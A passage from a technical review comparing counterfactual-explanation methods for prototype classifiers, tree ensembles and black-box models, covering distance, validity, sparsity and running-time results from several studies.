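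The tailored method changed fewer features under boundary distance than under relative similarity. The corner argument that keeps the number of changes low in linear programs does not apply to the quadratic programs, whose constraints are curved. The linear programs are slightly too strict because they require the full margin from every prototype with a different label, while the definition involves only the nearest one. They can therefore miss a closer counterfactual when there are several such prototypes.

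Nelder–Mead's high counts probably include many near-zero changes. Artelt and colleagues ignored changes below a small tolerance, but they report no reset pass and no distances that would show how much the extra changes matter. Suppose the tailored method changes four features by 0.5 each, and Nelder–Mead makes the same changes but also moves 23 other features by 0.01. Nelder–Mead's L1 distance is only 12% longer, but it changes almost seven times as many features. A reset pass might then remove most of the difference using a few dozen queries. If the extra changes were large, resetting them would more often make the answer invalid. Settling this would require both distances and counts, but the 2019 study reports only the distances and the 2022 study only the counts.

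### Where the counts nearly meet

Under the probability measure, the gap in the number of changed features almost disappears. In the main table, Nelder–Mead changes 13.0 of the 13 features on wine, and the tailored method changes 12.67. But Nelder–Mead's validity drops to 0.45 on wine and 0.40 on the fibrosis and pregnancy data.

Those figures come from a partly structured method that runs the solver for each class on an explicit formula built from the pairwise LVQ models. An appendix also gives results for Nelder–Mead applied directly to the certainty measure, which requires only query access to the model.

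| Data (features) | Direct: changed, validity | Class by class: changed, validity | Tailored: changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13) | 11.10, 0.45 | 13.00, 0.45 | 12.67 |
| Tumours (30) | 26.43, 0.69 | 30.00, 0.94 or 0.49 | 26.04 |
| Fibrosis (12) | 9.50, 0.50 | 11.75, 0.40 | 11.50 |
| Pregnancies (18) | 15.94, 0.82 | 17.39, 0.40 | 12.55 |

The main table gives a validity of 0.94 for the class-by-class method on the tumour data, but the appendix gives 0.49. One figure is presumably a misprint with its digits swapped. If 0.49 is correct, the class-by-class method did no better than the direct one on any dataset, despite using more knowledge of the model.

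The direct method even changed fewer features than the tailored one on the wine and fibrosis data. This is weak evidence in its favour, because about half of its answers were invalid, and an answer that stops short of the threshold can change fewer features for that reason alone. The paper doesn't specify whether the counts include invalid answers.

The class-by-class method's failures seem to depend more on the trained model and its threshold than on the individual input. Its validity of 0.40 on the fibrosis and pregnancy data has a variance of 0.24, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1 with that mean, which occurs only when every value is 0 or 1. If the variance is taken across the five cross-validation folds, the method succeeded almost always in two folds and almost never in the other three. Variance across individual inputs would also be 0.24 here, but then the direct method's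 validity of 0.82 would have a variance of 0.15, and the appendix reports 0.03.

Artelt and colleagues suspect that the more complicated formula made the search harder. The penalty may also have been too weak, because they weighted it the same as the distance and do not report raising the weight after a failure. For example, if the penalty equals the shortfall in certainty and the probability has to rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the original input has an objective of 0.3, which is lower than that of any counterfactual more than 0.3 away. But relative similarity also lies between 0 and 1, and Nelder–Mead nearly always succeeded with it, so a weak penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

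The tailored method's high counts also need explaining. The exact condition for the probability of a class to reach θ has the form

Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ≤ 1/θ − 1

with one term for each rival class, which is smaller the more clearly the requested class beats that rival. This condition is not convex. Artelt and colleagues replace it with a stricter one, in which no term may exceed an equal share of the total. With three classes and θ = 0.8, the terms may add up to 0.25, so each may be at most 0.125. An input with terms of 0.20 and 0.01 is valid, but the stricter condition rules it out, and the method may have to make a larger change than necessary.

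This may explain the result on wine, which has three classes, but it can't explain the tumour data. With two classes, the total comes from a single rival, so the replacement loses nothing. The probability is then relative similarity passed through the S-shaped curve, yet the tailored method changed 26.04 features instead of 12.69. A different threshold may account for some of the increase. Scaling may matter too. The tailored method for this measure had numerical problems with standardised data, so Artelt and colleagues ran it on the original units, while every other method used standardised features. The L1 optimum depends on the units, which makes the near-tie in the counts harder to interpret.

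They did not measure the tailored method's validity, because they expected its programs to guarantee validity. A check would have been useful on the wine data, since the published algorithm handles one rival class at a time and an answer that satisfies the condition for one rival may fail it for another. With ten classes and three prototypes per class in each pairwise model, the tailored method also has to solve 270 programs, while the class-by-class method solves ten harder problems.

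### The recall test

A short explanation can still be wrong, so Artelt and colleagues also tested whether the counterfactuals identify the features that caused a rejection. They added random noise to 30% of the features and kept the inputs that the classifier accepted without the noise but rejected with it. They measured recall, the share of the noisy features that the counterfactual changes.

Nelder–Mead and the nearest training example both had a recall of 1.0 in every setting. The tailored method had a recall of 0.96 to 1.0 with relative similarity, 0.75 to 1.0 with the probability measure, and 0.45 to 0.72 with boundary distance.

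A method that changes every feature gets perfect recall without distinguishing the noisy features from the rest. On the tumour data, nine of the 30 features are noisy, so changing all 30 finds all nine but also changes 21 that are not noisy. The study does not report precision, the share of changed features that were noisy, which would reveal this. Recall can also be perfect when some answers are invalid. With boundary distance on the pregnancy data, only 60% of Nelder–Mead's answers in this test were valid, but its recall was still 1.0.

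Low recall doesn't necessarily mean a counterfactual is bad either. The tailored method's 0.45 on the tumour data corresponds to about four of the nine noisy features. If correcting four is enough to get an answer from the classifier, the closest counterfactual need not change the other five. In the conference version, Artelt and colleagues also note that when features are correlated, changing one can make up for noise in another. They suggest that L2 distance might give more stable results, although it would probably make the explanations harder to interpret. Someone who wants the full list of faulty measurements, rather than the easiest way to get an answer, needs a different kind of explanation.

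### A surrogate built from queries

Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, describe another method that needs only queries. They sample inputs around the rejected one, query the model to see whether it rejects each sample, and fit a decision tree to the results. The tree is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the original near that input. Finding a counterfactual for the tree is easy, and they use it to explain the original model's decision.

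The method was tested on nearest-neighbour classifiers, naive Bayes classifiers and random forests, using the same four datasets as the LVQ study. The counterfactuals changed 0.52 to 1.43 features on average, far fewer than Nelder–Mead did on LVQ models. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and certainty measures differed.

These short explanations may often be wrong. The study checks whether the tree also rejects the original input, and agreement ranged from 31% to 100%. It does not report whether the original model accepts the proposed counterfactuals, so their validity is unknown. An average of less than one change also means that some explanations changed nothing. Perhaps the model rejected every sample near those inputs, so the tree had no accepted samples to separate from rejected ones. In the recall test, the counterfactuals identified only 4% to 50% of the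 noisy features.

One extra query would show whether a proposed counterfactual is valid. If it is, the user has a very sparse answer, and if not, Nelder–Mead could still start from it. The study did not try this combination.

Sparsity can also be built into the objective, as *Even if* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) proposes for semifactuals, which are changes that leave the decision as it was, such as "even if you had earned £5,000 more, the bank would still have refused". The objective penalises each changed feature beyond a user-set number, and the paper suggests minimising it with a general method such as Nelder–Mead. The resulting semifactuals changed about one feature. Finding a semifactual is easier than finding a counterfactual, because the original input already has the required outcome. A typical starting simplex for Nelder–Mead contains the original input and points that each differ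 from it in one feature, so the search can stop at one of those points. To find a counterfactual that needs several changes, the search has to move away from them.

### Newer methods for related models

No later study seems to have repeated the LVQ comparisons with a better penalty or a reset pass, but two papers from 2026 show how much exploiting a model's structure can speed up related problems. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) explains why a linear model rejects an input by finding the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a rejection whatever values the other features take. This explains why the model declines to answer, whereas a counterfactual would show what would make it answer, but the choice between solvers is similar. The paper's exact integer program took an average of 1.8 milliseconds for each rejected tumour case, while Anchors, a sampling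 method that only queries the model, took 5 seconds. On images of handwritten digits with 784 features, the averages were 0.17 seconds and 5 minutes. Anchors gave shorter explanations, but without any guarantee that they were correct.

For LVQ itself, Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026), in *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, do without an optimiser. They compute a point on the boundary between the nearest prototype and one from the requested class in one of three ways:

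- Go straight to the boundary along the shortest path.
- Go towards the prototype from the requested class and stop at the boundary.
- Take the midpoint between the two prototypes, whatever the original input is.

From the input (0, 1) in the running example, these give (1.2, 1.6), (1.37, 1.26) and (1.6, 0.8), at L2 distances of 1.34, 1.40 and 1.61. Each takes a few arithmetic operations per feature, less work than solving one linear program. The method requires the user to measure change with the same distance the classifier uses, and it usually changes nearly every feature, so it suits users who care more about L2 proximity than sparsity. It uses only two prototypes, and a third may be closer to the computed point and give it another label, so Kaden and colleagues check the label afterwards. If the check fails, the user can fall back on the tailored programs, which account for every prototype.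 Kaden and colleagues illustrate the method on handwritten digits but do not compare it with any solver.

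## Comparisons with proven optima on tree ensembles

Several of the comparisons on prototype classifiers were between two heuristics, so they couldn't show how far either was from the closest counterfactual. For many tree ensembles, exact solvers can find that counterfactual. Researchers can then measure how much farther than necessary each method moves the input, whether it only queries the forest or also uses the structure of its trees. They can also tell when a search fails even though a counterfactual exists.

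Comparing two methods only with each other can hide how far both are from the optimum. On one dataset below, the black-box library DiCE moves inputs 4.8 times as far as necessary, and LIRE, a heuristic that uses the trees' structure, moves them 3.4 times as far as necessary. A direct comparison would show only that DiCE moves inputs about 40% farther than LIRE.

### Distances and failure rates

In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna and colleagues trained random forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. Their five datasets concern reoffending (COMPAS), credit risk (FICO), breast cancer, diabetes and three kinds of seed. They searched for counterfactuals to 1,000 inputs per forest and ran the whole experiment five times.

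They describe their generic baseline, DiCE, as gradient-free and sampling-based, which fits its random mode, although they don't name the mode. The other three heuristics use the structure of the trees. Feature tweaking tries to change one tree's vote at a time, LIRE searches the regions that contain data, and EECE combines both ideas. The table gives each method's distance as a ratio to the proven optimum, with the share of failed searches in brackets, which was zero for LIRE and EECE.

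| Data | DiCE | Feature tweaking | LIRE | EECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.0 (15.1%) | 1.0 (41.4%) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Credit | 1.3 (16.6%) | 1.0 (63.0%) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Breast cancer | 2.8 (2.2%) | 1.6 (93.2%) | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Diabetes | 4.4 (1.0%) | 3.2 (79.3%) | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Seeds | 4.8 (1.0%) | 1.9 (78.5%) | 3.4 | 2.3 |

DiCE's counterfactuals matched the optimal distance on COMPAS and were 30% farther away than optimal on the credit data. On the other three datasets, they were about three to five times as far away as necessary. DiCE failed most often on COMPAS and the credit data. The distance comparisons cover only successful searches, so they may be too favourable to DiCE. The exact solvers found a counterfactual for every input, so one existed each time DiCE failed.

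Using the trees' structure did not guarantee a better result. Feature tweaking failed on 41% to 93% of inputs, far more often than DiCE. LIRE always succeeded, but its counterfactuals were only modestly closer to the input than DiCE's on the breast cancer dataset and slightly farther away on COMPAS. EECE was the best heuristic overall, but its counterfactuals on the seeds dataset were more than twice as far from the input as the optimal ones.

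The size of the forest affected the methods differently. On the diabetes data, increasing the forest from five trees to 100 lowered DiCE's ratio from 5.8 to 4.4 but raised LIRE's from 1.7 to 2.4. DiCE's counterfactuals were therefore more than three times as far away as LIRE's in the small forest, but less than twice as far in the large one. Feature tweaking's failure rate on the same data rose from 56% to 79%. The trends were similar on the breast cancer and seeds data.

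Earlier results for feature tweaking were also poor. In 2021, Parmentier and Vidal compared it with their exact method, OCEAN, on eight datasets with 20 inputs each and forests of the same size. On six datasets, feature tweaking's counterfactuals were 1.4 to 31.7 times the optimal distance from the inputs, and on the other two it found no valid counterfactuals. OCEAN was also faster on all of those six.

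The ratio of 31.7 probably overstates how poor the result was. It comes from data on online news articles, where the mean optimal distance in another experiment from the same paper was only about 0.01, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. The lowest ratio, 1.4, comes from data on phishing websites, where the mean optimal distance was 0.78. At those distances, both ratios mean an extra distance of about 0.3, or roughly a third of one feature's range. *Counterfactual Maps* reports ratios without the average optimal distances, so the differences between its ratios may also reflect differences in optimal distance.

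Results for feature tweaking also conflict. In 2023, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that it succeeded for all ten breast cancer inputs they tried, but Khouna and colleagues later recorded a 93% failure rate on breast cancer data. Both teams used the same public code and forests of 100 trees. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada grew their trees in full, and the teams may have used different settings for how far the method moves past each threshold. Neither paper resolves the conflict.

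### Where the extra distance comes from

Khouna and colleagues print the counterfactuals for four breast cancer inputs, each with nine cell features rated from 1 to 10. These examples show details that the average ratios leave out, including the number of features changed. Each table entry below gives the L1 distance, then the number of changed features.

| Input | Optimum | DiCE | LIRE | EECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
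| 1 | 8, with 4 or 5 changed | 12, 4 | 10, 6 | 9, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 4 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 15, 4 | 13, 4 | 5, 3 |
| 4 | 9, 3 | 22, 5 | 20, 5 | 9, 3 |

Most of DiCE's extra distance comes from moving features too far. On the third input, DiCE and the optimum both change four features. The optimum lowers each by one point, while DiCE lowers the rating for bare nuclei from 10 to 1. DiCE also raises two ratings that the optimum lowers. Returning those two to their original values would cut the distance from 15 to 11 if the result stayed valid, which one or two queries could check.

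On the first input, the two exact methods return different counterfactuals at the same distance of 8, one changing four features and the other five. EECE's counterfactual is one point farther away but changes only two features, which many people would find more useful. Four hand-picked inputs can't show how common such cases are, and the paper doesn't report the average number of changed features.

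A counterfactual may also have to be farther from the original input to be realistic. In their study of constraint programming, Khouna and colleagues used an isolation forest to check whether optimal counterfactuals were plausible. Only 18% passed on the seeds dataset and 22% on breast cancer, against 96% on an income dataset. When Parmentier and Vidal (2021) required plausibility, the mean optimal distance on credit card data rose from 0.03 to 0.56.

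DiCE's ratio of 4.8 therefore doesn't prove that its answers on seeds are worse advice than the optimum. But random sampling isn't designed to produce realistic inputs either, and *Counterfactual Maps* doesn't report how many of DiCE's answers were plausible. A fair test would compare DiCE's answers with the closest plausible counterfactuals, which OCEAN and the constraint programming method can both find.

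### Running times

The next table shows how many seconds Khouna and colleagues needed to compute 1,000 explanations, including preparation. Their own exact method, counterfactual maps, lists the forest's regions once and then looks up the nearest one for each input.

| Data | DiCE | OCEAN (exact) | Maps (exact) | Feature tweaking | LIRE | EECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1,483 | 624 | 2 | 239 | 3 | 70 |
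| Credit | 1,885 | 1,279 | 19 | 732 | 57 | 98 |
| Breast cancer | 1,951 | 1,146 | 602 | 107 | 5 | 24 |
| Diabetes | 1,278 | 42,997 | 499 | 178 | 18 | 45 |
| Seeds | 866 | 5,072 | 129 | 56 | 3 | 20 |

OCEAN was faster than DiCE on three datasets, even though it proved each answer optimal. It was about six times slower on seeds and 34 times slower on diabetes, where it took 12 hours against DiCE's 21 minutes. DiCE's times varied much less, from about one to two seconds per explanation. Some of that time is probably library overhead, since a forest of this size can label 1,000 inputs in a fraction of a second.

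The maps were faster than DiCE on every dataset and found closer counterfactuals on all but COMPAS, where DiCE's were equally close when it found one. In this test, someone with access to the whole forest would have gained nothing by using DiCE, at least for 1,000 explanations.

When only a few explanations are needed, building a map may take more time than it saves. On the breast cancer dataset, preparation took 557 seconds, while OCEAN needed about 1.1 seconds per input after a short set-up, so the map becomes faster only after about 500 explanations. On the diabetes dataset, where OCEAN needed 43 seconds per input, the map becomes faster after 11 explanations.

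The variant of the maps that stops early needs less preparation. With a limit of a million regions, it cut preparation time for breast cancer forests with 100 trees of depth 8 from 532 seconds to 18, and every answer was still provably optimal. With a limit of 10,000 regions on diabetes, however, it could prove at most 1% of its answers optimal, and its distances were 66% to 80% longer than the optimum.

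### The fastest exact solver

OCEAN's reported times depend on what is timed and on the solver's precision. Its median time on breast cancer was 1.1 seconds per input in *Counterfactual Maps* and 7.2 in the later constraint programming study. The later study includes the time to build the mathematical model for each input, while *Counterfactual Maps* reports a single preparation time for all 1,000 inputs. The later study also requires tighter numerical precision from the solver. At 7.2 seconds per input, OCEAN would have been slower than DiCE on breast cancer.

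That study compares four exact approaches on ten datasets, with 250 searches per configuration and a 900-second limit on each search. For random forests of 100 trees with depth 5, Khouna and colleagues report median times of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for CPCF, their constraint programming method, and 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. CPCF was faster on every dataset. Most of its advantage comes from building the model faster, because the two methods took about the same time once the search had started.

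The best solver depends on how the trees vote:

- With hard voting, where each tree casts one vote for a class, the MaxSAT method was usually fastest. CPCF coped better as the number of trees grew.
- With soft voting, where each tree contributes a score for every class, CPCF was fastest and MaxSAT became inefficient.
- With XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, CPCF was again fastest.

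Random forests in scikit-learn use soft voting, so CPCF is the natural first choice for them. OCEAN remains competitive when a user builds the model once for many inputs and the trees have a moderate number of thresholds per feature. MACE, the logic-based method of Karimi and colleagues, was rarely competitive. It exceeded 900 seconds on four of the eight datasets in Parmentier and Vidal's 2021 experiments.

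For the standard forests, CPCF and OCEAN proved more than 99% of the answers optimal within the time limit. Both keep the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the optimal distance, so a user can stop early and know how much improvement is still possible. CPCF usually got close to the optimum sooner. Requiring plausibility raised its median times to between 9 and 43 seconds, which may be too slow for an interactive website but is fine for a letter to a rejected applicant.

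### The dispute over scaling

In 2021, Parmentier and Vidal wrote that OCEAN scales to large datasets and tree ensembles and finds optimal explanations within seconds. Two years later, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada replied that such claims "just do not hold up". They objected that the published tests used shallow trees and few features. Random forests normally grow each tree fully because limiting the depth reduces accuracy, and fully grown trees are often more than 30 levels deep.

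Their own tests used 100 fully grown trees, ten inputs per dataset and a single processor core. A whole dataset counted as a timeout if any input took more than 500 seconds. OCEAN averaged 2 to 5 seconds on two small datasets. On Spambase, an email dataset with 57 features, it averaged 76 seconds under L2 distance and timed out under L1. It also timed out on the other five datasets, including a yeast dataset with only eight features but ten classes.

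LIRE needed at most 1.3 seconds per input, even with 1,000 trees and 2,400 features. But where OCEAN finished, LIRE's counterfactuals were 2.1 to 2.6 times as far from the input as the optimum on the small datasets, and 11 times as far on Spambase. On breast cancer, the ratio under L1 distance was 2.2, close to the 2.3 that Khouna and colleagues later measured with their own version of LIRE.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada understated the greatest depth tested in the earlier paper, giving it as 5. Parmentier and Vidal had also tested depths up to 8, where OCEAN averaged between 5 and 73 seconds. Those results still support the wider objection, since OCEAN's time on the online news data rose from 0.22 seconds at depth 3 to 73 seconds at depth 8, roughly tripling with each extra level.

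Newer results settle part of the dispute by showing that exact methods can handle realistic forests on small datasets. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna and colleagues found proven optima for forests with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and for forests with 100 trees of depth 12. Fully grown trees for the breast cancer data have an average depth of about 9, so a limit of 12 hardly restricts them. Preparing the map took 538 seconds at depth 12, almost the same as at depth 8. However, the largest map, for 1,000 trees, took nearly two hours to prepare.

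Having more than two classes need not make the search slow either. CPCF's median time on seeds, which has three classes, was 1.6 seconds. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, studied adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier err. Finding the smallest such change is the same search problem as finding the nearest counterfactual. In their tests on boosted trees that sort 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes, an exact solver averaged 33 seconds under L2 distance. When they measured distance by the largest change in any one feature, it needed 375 seconds, and on a physics dataset it needed 52 minutes.

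None of these studies found proven optima for fully grown random forests on datasets like yeast or letter recognition, where OCEAN timed out in 2023. The constraint programming study includes Spambase, but only with trees up to depth 8. For the hardest forests, nobody knows how far DiCE or any other black-box method is from the closest counterfactual. The gap could be smaller or larger than the gaps measured so far, which all come from models that an exact solver could handle.

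### Which data have a small gap

DiCE came close to the optimum on COMPAS and the credit data. In the versions Khouna and colleagues used, these are the only two datasets whose features are all binary or categorical. DiCE's ratio was 2.8 on the breast cancer data, whose ratings have ten levels, and 4.4 and 4.8 on the diabetes and seeds data, which contain only numerical features.

Random sampling can easily overshoot on a numerical feature, but not on a binary one, which has only one other value. If the original value is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 and any value above 0.42 gives the desired prediction, a random valid value is on average 0.31 away, while the nearest is about 0.02 away. DiCE can move continuous features back towards their original values after sampling, which should reduce this overshoot, but Khouna and colleagues don't state whether they used this step.

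The number of thresholds also supports this. Numerical features usually give a forest many distinct thresholds, which divide the input space into more regions. The search tree for the map has about 280 nodes on COMPAS and 4,800 on the credit data, compared with 1.6 to 4.5 million on the other three datasets. The feature tweaking results hint at the same pattern. The method's ratio on COMPAS was 4.5 in Parmentier and Vidal's 2021 test, where two features were numerical, and 1.0 in the 2026 test, where none were, although the tests also differed in code, inputs and how they averaged the distances.

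The number of features doesn't explain DiCE's results. The credit data have the most features, ten, but a small gap, while the seeds data have seven and the largest gap. But a range of six to ten features is too narrow to reveal much. The adversarial studies cover a wider range. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) compared a black-box attack with the exact optimum on nine datasets, and *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) described the two distances as comparable for boosted trees. Results from Zhang and colleagues a year later show that whether the distances are comparable depends heavily on the data.

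"An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles" compares its own heuristic, LT-Attack, with SignOPT and HSJA, which use only the model's labels. SignOPT and HSJA start from a valid input and move along the boundary towards the original. LT-Attack uses the structure of the trees and improves a valid input by changing the leaf it reaches in one tree at a time. The table gives the mean optimal L2 distance for ordinary boosted trees and the ratio of each method's distance to that optimum.

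| Data | Optimal distance | SignOPT | HSJA | LT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.280 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Diabetes | 0.073 | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| ijcnn | 0.043 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.043 | 27.9 | 33.7 | 1.67 |
| Images of clothing | 0.049 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 1.49 |

The optimal distance is the same on the digits as on ijcnn, a benchmark with far fewer features, but SignOPT's distance is 28 times the optimum on the digits and 1.2 times on ijcnn. A label-only search needs queries to find which way to move, and this is harder with 784 pixels. LT-Attack stayed within 70% of the optimum on all five datasets, so a heuristic that uses the trees' structure can do well where the black-box methods do badly.

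On diabetes, the two label-only methods were 45% and 68% above the optimum, while DiCE was 340% above it in the 2026 test. The forests and distance measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that numerical features alone need not cause a large gap and that much of DiCE's gap comes from its search method.

Zhang and colleagues also tested boosted trees trained to resist adversarial examples. On the digits, this training raised the optimal L2 distance from 0.043 to 0.670 and lowered the ratio of SignOPT's distance to the optimum from 28 to 4.6. But SignOPT's excess distance over the optimum doubled, from about 1.2 to 2.4, so the ratio fell only because the optimum was farther away.

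The five datasets don't show which trait makes DiCE's gap small, because COMPAS and the credit data differ from the other three in size as well as feature type. They have thousands of cases each, while the others have between 210 and 768. A cleaner test would be to round the numerical features of one dataset to two, five, ten and a hundred levels, train a forest on each version and measure the gap. If the gap grew with the number of levels, that would be good evidence that thresholds matter, because the cases and the number of features would stay the same.

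## Tests with stronger black-box methods

Most black-box results so far come from Nelder–Mead and DiCE's sampling. If these are weak solvers, a better search could narrow the gap to the tailored methods without access to the model's internals.

### Five methods that only query the model

In 2022, Virgolin and Fracaros compared five methods that use only a model's predictions: Nelder–Mead, growing spheres, DiCE, LORE and their own genetic search, CoGS. LORE generates inputs around the original, fits a decision tree to their labels and extracts rules from the tree. Virgolin and Fracaros changed the original input to satisfy the shortest rule. When the result was invalid, they pushed its numerical features further, up to 15 times.

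The tests used random forests and neural networks tuned on five datasets with 506 to 2,000 cases and 10 to 20 features. Each method ran five times per input (LORE ran three times), and only the best result counted. Any feature could change, because only DiCE and CoGS can handle restrictions on changes. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which each method found a valid counterfactual, with forests before the slash and networks after it.

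| Method | Credit risk | Income | House prices | Productivity | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| DiCE (genetic) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Growing spheres | 46 / 87 | 89 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 86 / 51 | 30 / 49 |
| LORE | 56 / 52 | 20 / 28 | 68 / 68 | 24 / 76 | 60 / 84 |
| Nelder–Mead | 8 / 14 | 5 / 11 | 4 / 9 | 3 / 11 | 14 / 51 |

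Nelder–Mead nearly always succeeded on LVQ models when its objective included a graded measure of certainty. In this test it had only labels, a limit of 100 iterations and SciPy's default settings. Those settings build the starting simplex by changing each non-zero feature by 5%. If the search started at the original input, every corner of the simplex would usually have been an invalid counterfactual. The low success rate therefore reflects the set-up as much as the method.

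Growing spheres succeeded every time on the house-price dataset, which has only one categorical feature. It did worse on the other datasets, where it had to treat more categorical features as numbers.

The distances are harder to compare because Virgolin and Fracaros plot each method's loss relative to that of CoGS, and only for successful searches. The loss gives equal weight to distance and the share of features changed. DiCE, growing spheres and LORE usually had a higher loss than CoGS. Nelder–Mead's loss was very similar to that of CoGS on the few inputs it solved. On forests, CoGS and the default configuration of DiCE were the fastest, and LORE was much slower than the rest.

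The methods did not all have the same objective or budget. CoGS, Nelder–Mead and one of two DiCE configurations minimised the loss the study used for scoring. The other DiCE configuration kept its default weights, growing spheres minimises L2 distance, and LORE searches for a short rule. LORE also ran for a tenth as many generations as CoGS, and on only five inputs per fold. The fairest comparison is between CoGS and the DiCE configuration with matching weights, since both are genetic searches with similar settings.

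Even so, the results suggest that the choice of solver explains part of DiCE's gap on tree ensembles. Khouna and colleagues probably used DiCE's random mode. In preliminary tests, Virgolin and Fracaros found DiCE's genetic mode substantially better than its random mode, and CoGS then beat the genetic mode. DiCE's distance ratios of 2.8 to 4.8 on numerical data probably overstate the gap that a good black-box solver would leave. How much is unknown, because Virgolin and Fracaros did not compare CoGS with a proven optimum. Running CoGS on the forests that Khouna and colleagues solved exactly would provide that comparison.

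CoGS also needs about 100,000 queries per run, so five runs take about 500,000 per explanation. That is feasible for a bank with its own model, but an auditor paying a tenth of a penny per query would spend about £500 on each applicant.

### A genetic search against a logic solver

Schleich and Zhang (2021) compared GeCo, a different genetic search, with MACE, Karimi and colleagues' logic-based method. GeCo starts from the original input alone and adds changes gradually, so it tries candidates with few changes first. It draws new values from a dataset and stops when its best candidates are all valid and another generation produces no better ones. On forests of 500 trees, it examined an average of 15,000 to 63,000 candidates per explanation. It can use the model's code to evaluate candidates faster, but not to decide where to search.

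MACE repeatedly halves the range in which the shortest distance must lie and stops when the range is no wider than a tolerance ε. This takes about 10 solver calls for ε = 0.001 and 17 for ε = 0.00001.

Schleich and Zhang used 5,000 refused inputs from data on credit card defaults and census incomes. They had to use a single decision tree because MACE averaged 30 minutes per explanation on random forests. Both methods minimised L1 distance with the same restrictions on which features could change.

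GeCo's counterfactuals were, on average, closer to the original inputs than MACE's. On the credit card data, they changed an average of 1.27 features, compared with 3.39 for MACE. GeCo took less than 0.3 seconds per explanation and was about 20 times faster than MACE.

A heuristic can't find a closer counterfactual than an exact method under the same distance and constraints, so MACE must have stopped short of the optimum. Schleich and Zhang ran it with a tolerance of 0.001. MACE averages the distance over all features, so on the credit card data, which has 14 features, its answer could be farther than the optimum by up to 1.4% of one feature's range.

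That is a lot for this dataset, as Karimi and colleagues showed in 2019. With a tolerance of 0.001, MACE's counterfactuals for a decision tree were on average 66% closer than the nearest training case with the requested label. With a tolerance of 0.00001, they were 96% closer, and the average running time rose from 8 to 18 seconds. On the census data, the tighter tolerance improved the figure only from 80% to 81%, so the looser tolerance could explain only a small lead for GeCo there.

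The tolerance can also inflate the number of changed features. For one person in the census data, GeCo raised capital gains from 0 to 4,787. MACE raised them to 4,826 and also raised capital losses from 0 to 20. Capital losses in these data go up to about 4,400, so the extra change is about 0.5% of that feature's range, or 0.0004 when averaged over 12 features, which is within the tolerance. The difference in capital gains is even smaller relative to their range, which goes up to about 100,000. MACE's answer is therefore almost as close as GeCo's but changes two features instead of one. A reset pass might remove many such changes, and MACE can also minimise the number of changed features directly.

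The comparison therefore doesn't show that genetic search beats exact search, but it does show that GeCo's average distance was within 0.001 of the optimum. MACE's average was at most 0.001 above the optimum, and GeCo's was lower than MACE's. On the credit card data, where the closest counterfactuals are very near the original inputs, GeCo's average distance could still be a large multiple of the optimum.

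A single tree is also an odd test for either method, because a user who has the tree can find the exact answer almost instantly by clamping. Genetic search is more useful for forests and other models where exact search is slow, but Schleich and Zhang had no MACE results for those models to compare it with.

One test of GeCo used artificial classifiers with a known closest counterfactual. Each classifier accepts an input only if every feature in a set of one to 12 passes its threshold. GeCo found a valid counterfactual for all 100 inputs, always at a distance close to the optimum. Sampling five times as many values narrowed the remaining gap but doubled the running time when all 12 features had to change.

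This test was easier than most real problems. For a refused input, the artificial classifiers return 0.5 minus the distance to the closest counterfactual, so a higher score always means the search is closer to a counterfactual. Real models' scores rarely track this distance so reliably.

The choice of objective mattered here too. When GeCo minimised only L1 distance, it changed an average of 4.4 features where four were enough. When it also minimised the number of changed features, it changed exactly four. With this combined objective, GeCo changed only one feature in every explanation on the credit card and census data, although sometimes by a larger amount.

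### Training data as a third source of information

GeCo takes its feature values from a dataset, which someone with only a prediction interface may not have. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, rely on training data even more. Their method first finds the nearest training case that has a different label and that the model classifies correctly. It then copies values from this neighbour into the original input, one feature at a time:

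1. For each feature that still differs, copy the neighbour's value and query the model.
2. Keep the copy with the highest reward.
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat with the remaining features.

In the sparsity version, the reward is the improvement in the model's score. The proximity version divides this improvement by the added distance, and a third version favours inputs that resemble the training data.

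For the model that accepts when 2a + b ≥ 4, suppose the nearest accepted training case to (0, 0) is (2.4, 1). Copying a gives a score of 4.8 and copying b gives 1, so NICE copies a and returns (2.4, 0). This changes only one feature but is 20% farther away than the closest counterfactual, (2, 0). NICE stops there because it uses only values from the original input and the neighbour. A binary search on a would remove most of the extra distance with about ten more queries.

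With a less convenient neighbour, such as (0.5, 3.2), copying either value alone does not change the prediction, so NICE copies both and returns the neighbour, at a distance of 3.7. In the worst case NICE ends at the neighbour, so its answer is always valid.

The search needs few queries. If the neighbour differs in k features, there are at most k(k + 1)/2 copies to test, which is 210 for 20 features. At a tenth of a penny per query, that would cost 21p, compared with £500 for five runs of CoGS. The user also needs the model's predictions for the training data, but only once.

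Brughmans and colleagues tested ten methods on 40 datasets, using a neural network and a random forest for each dataset and 200 inputs per model. The table shows six of the methods. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 10, and each cell gives the neural network's result first, then the random forest's.

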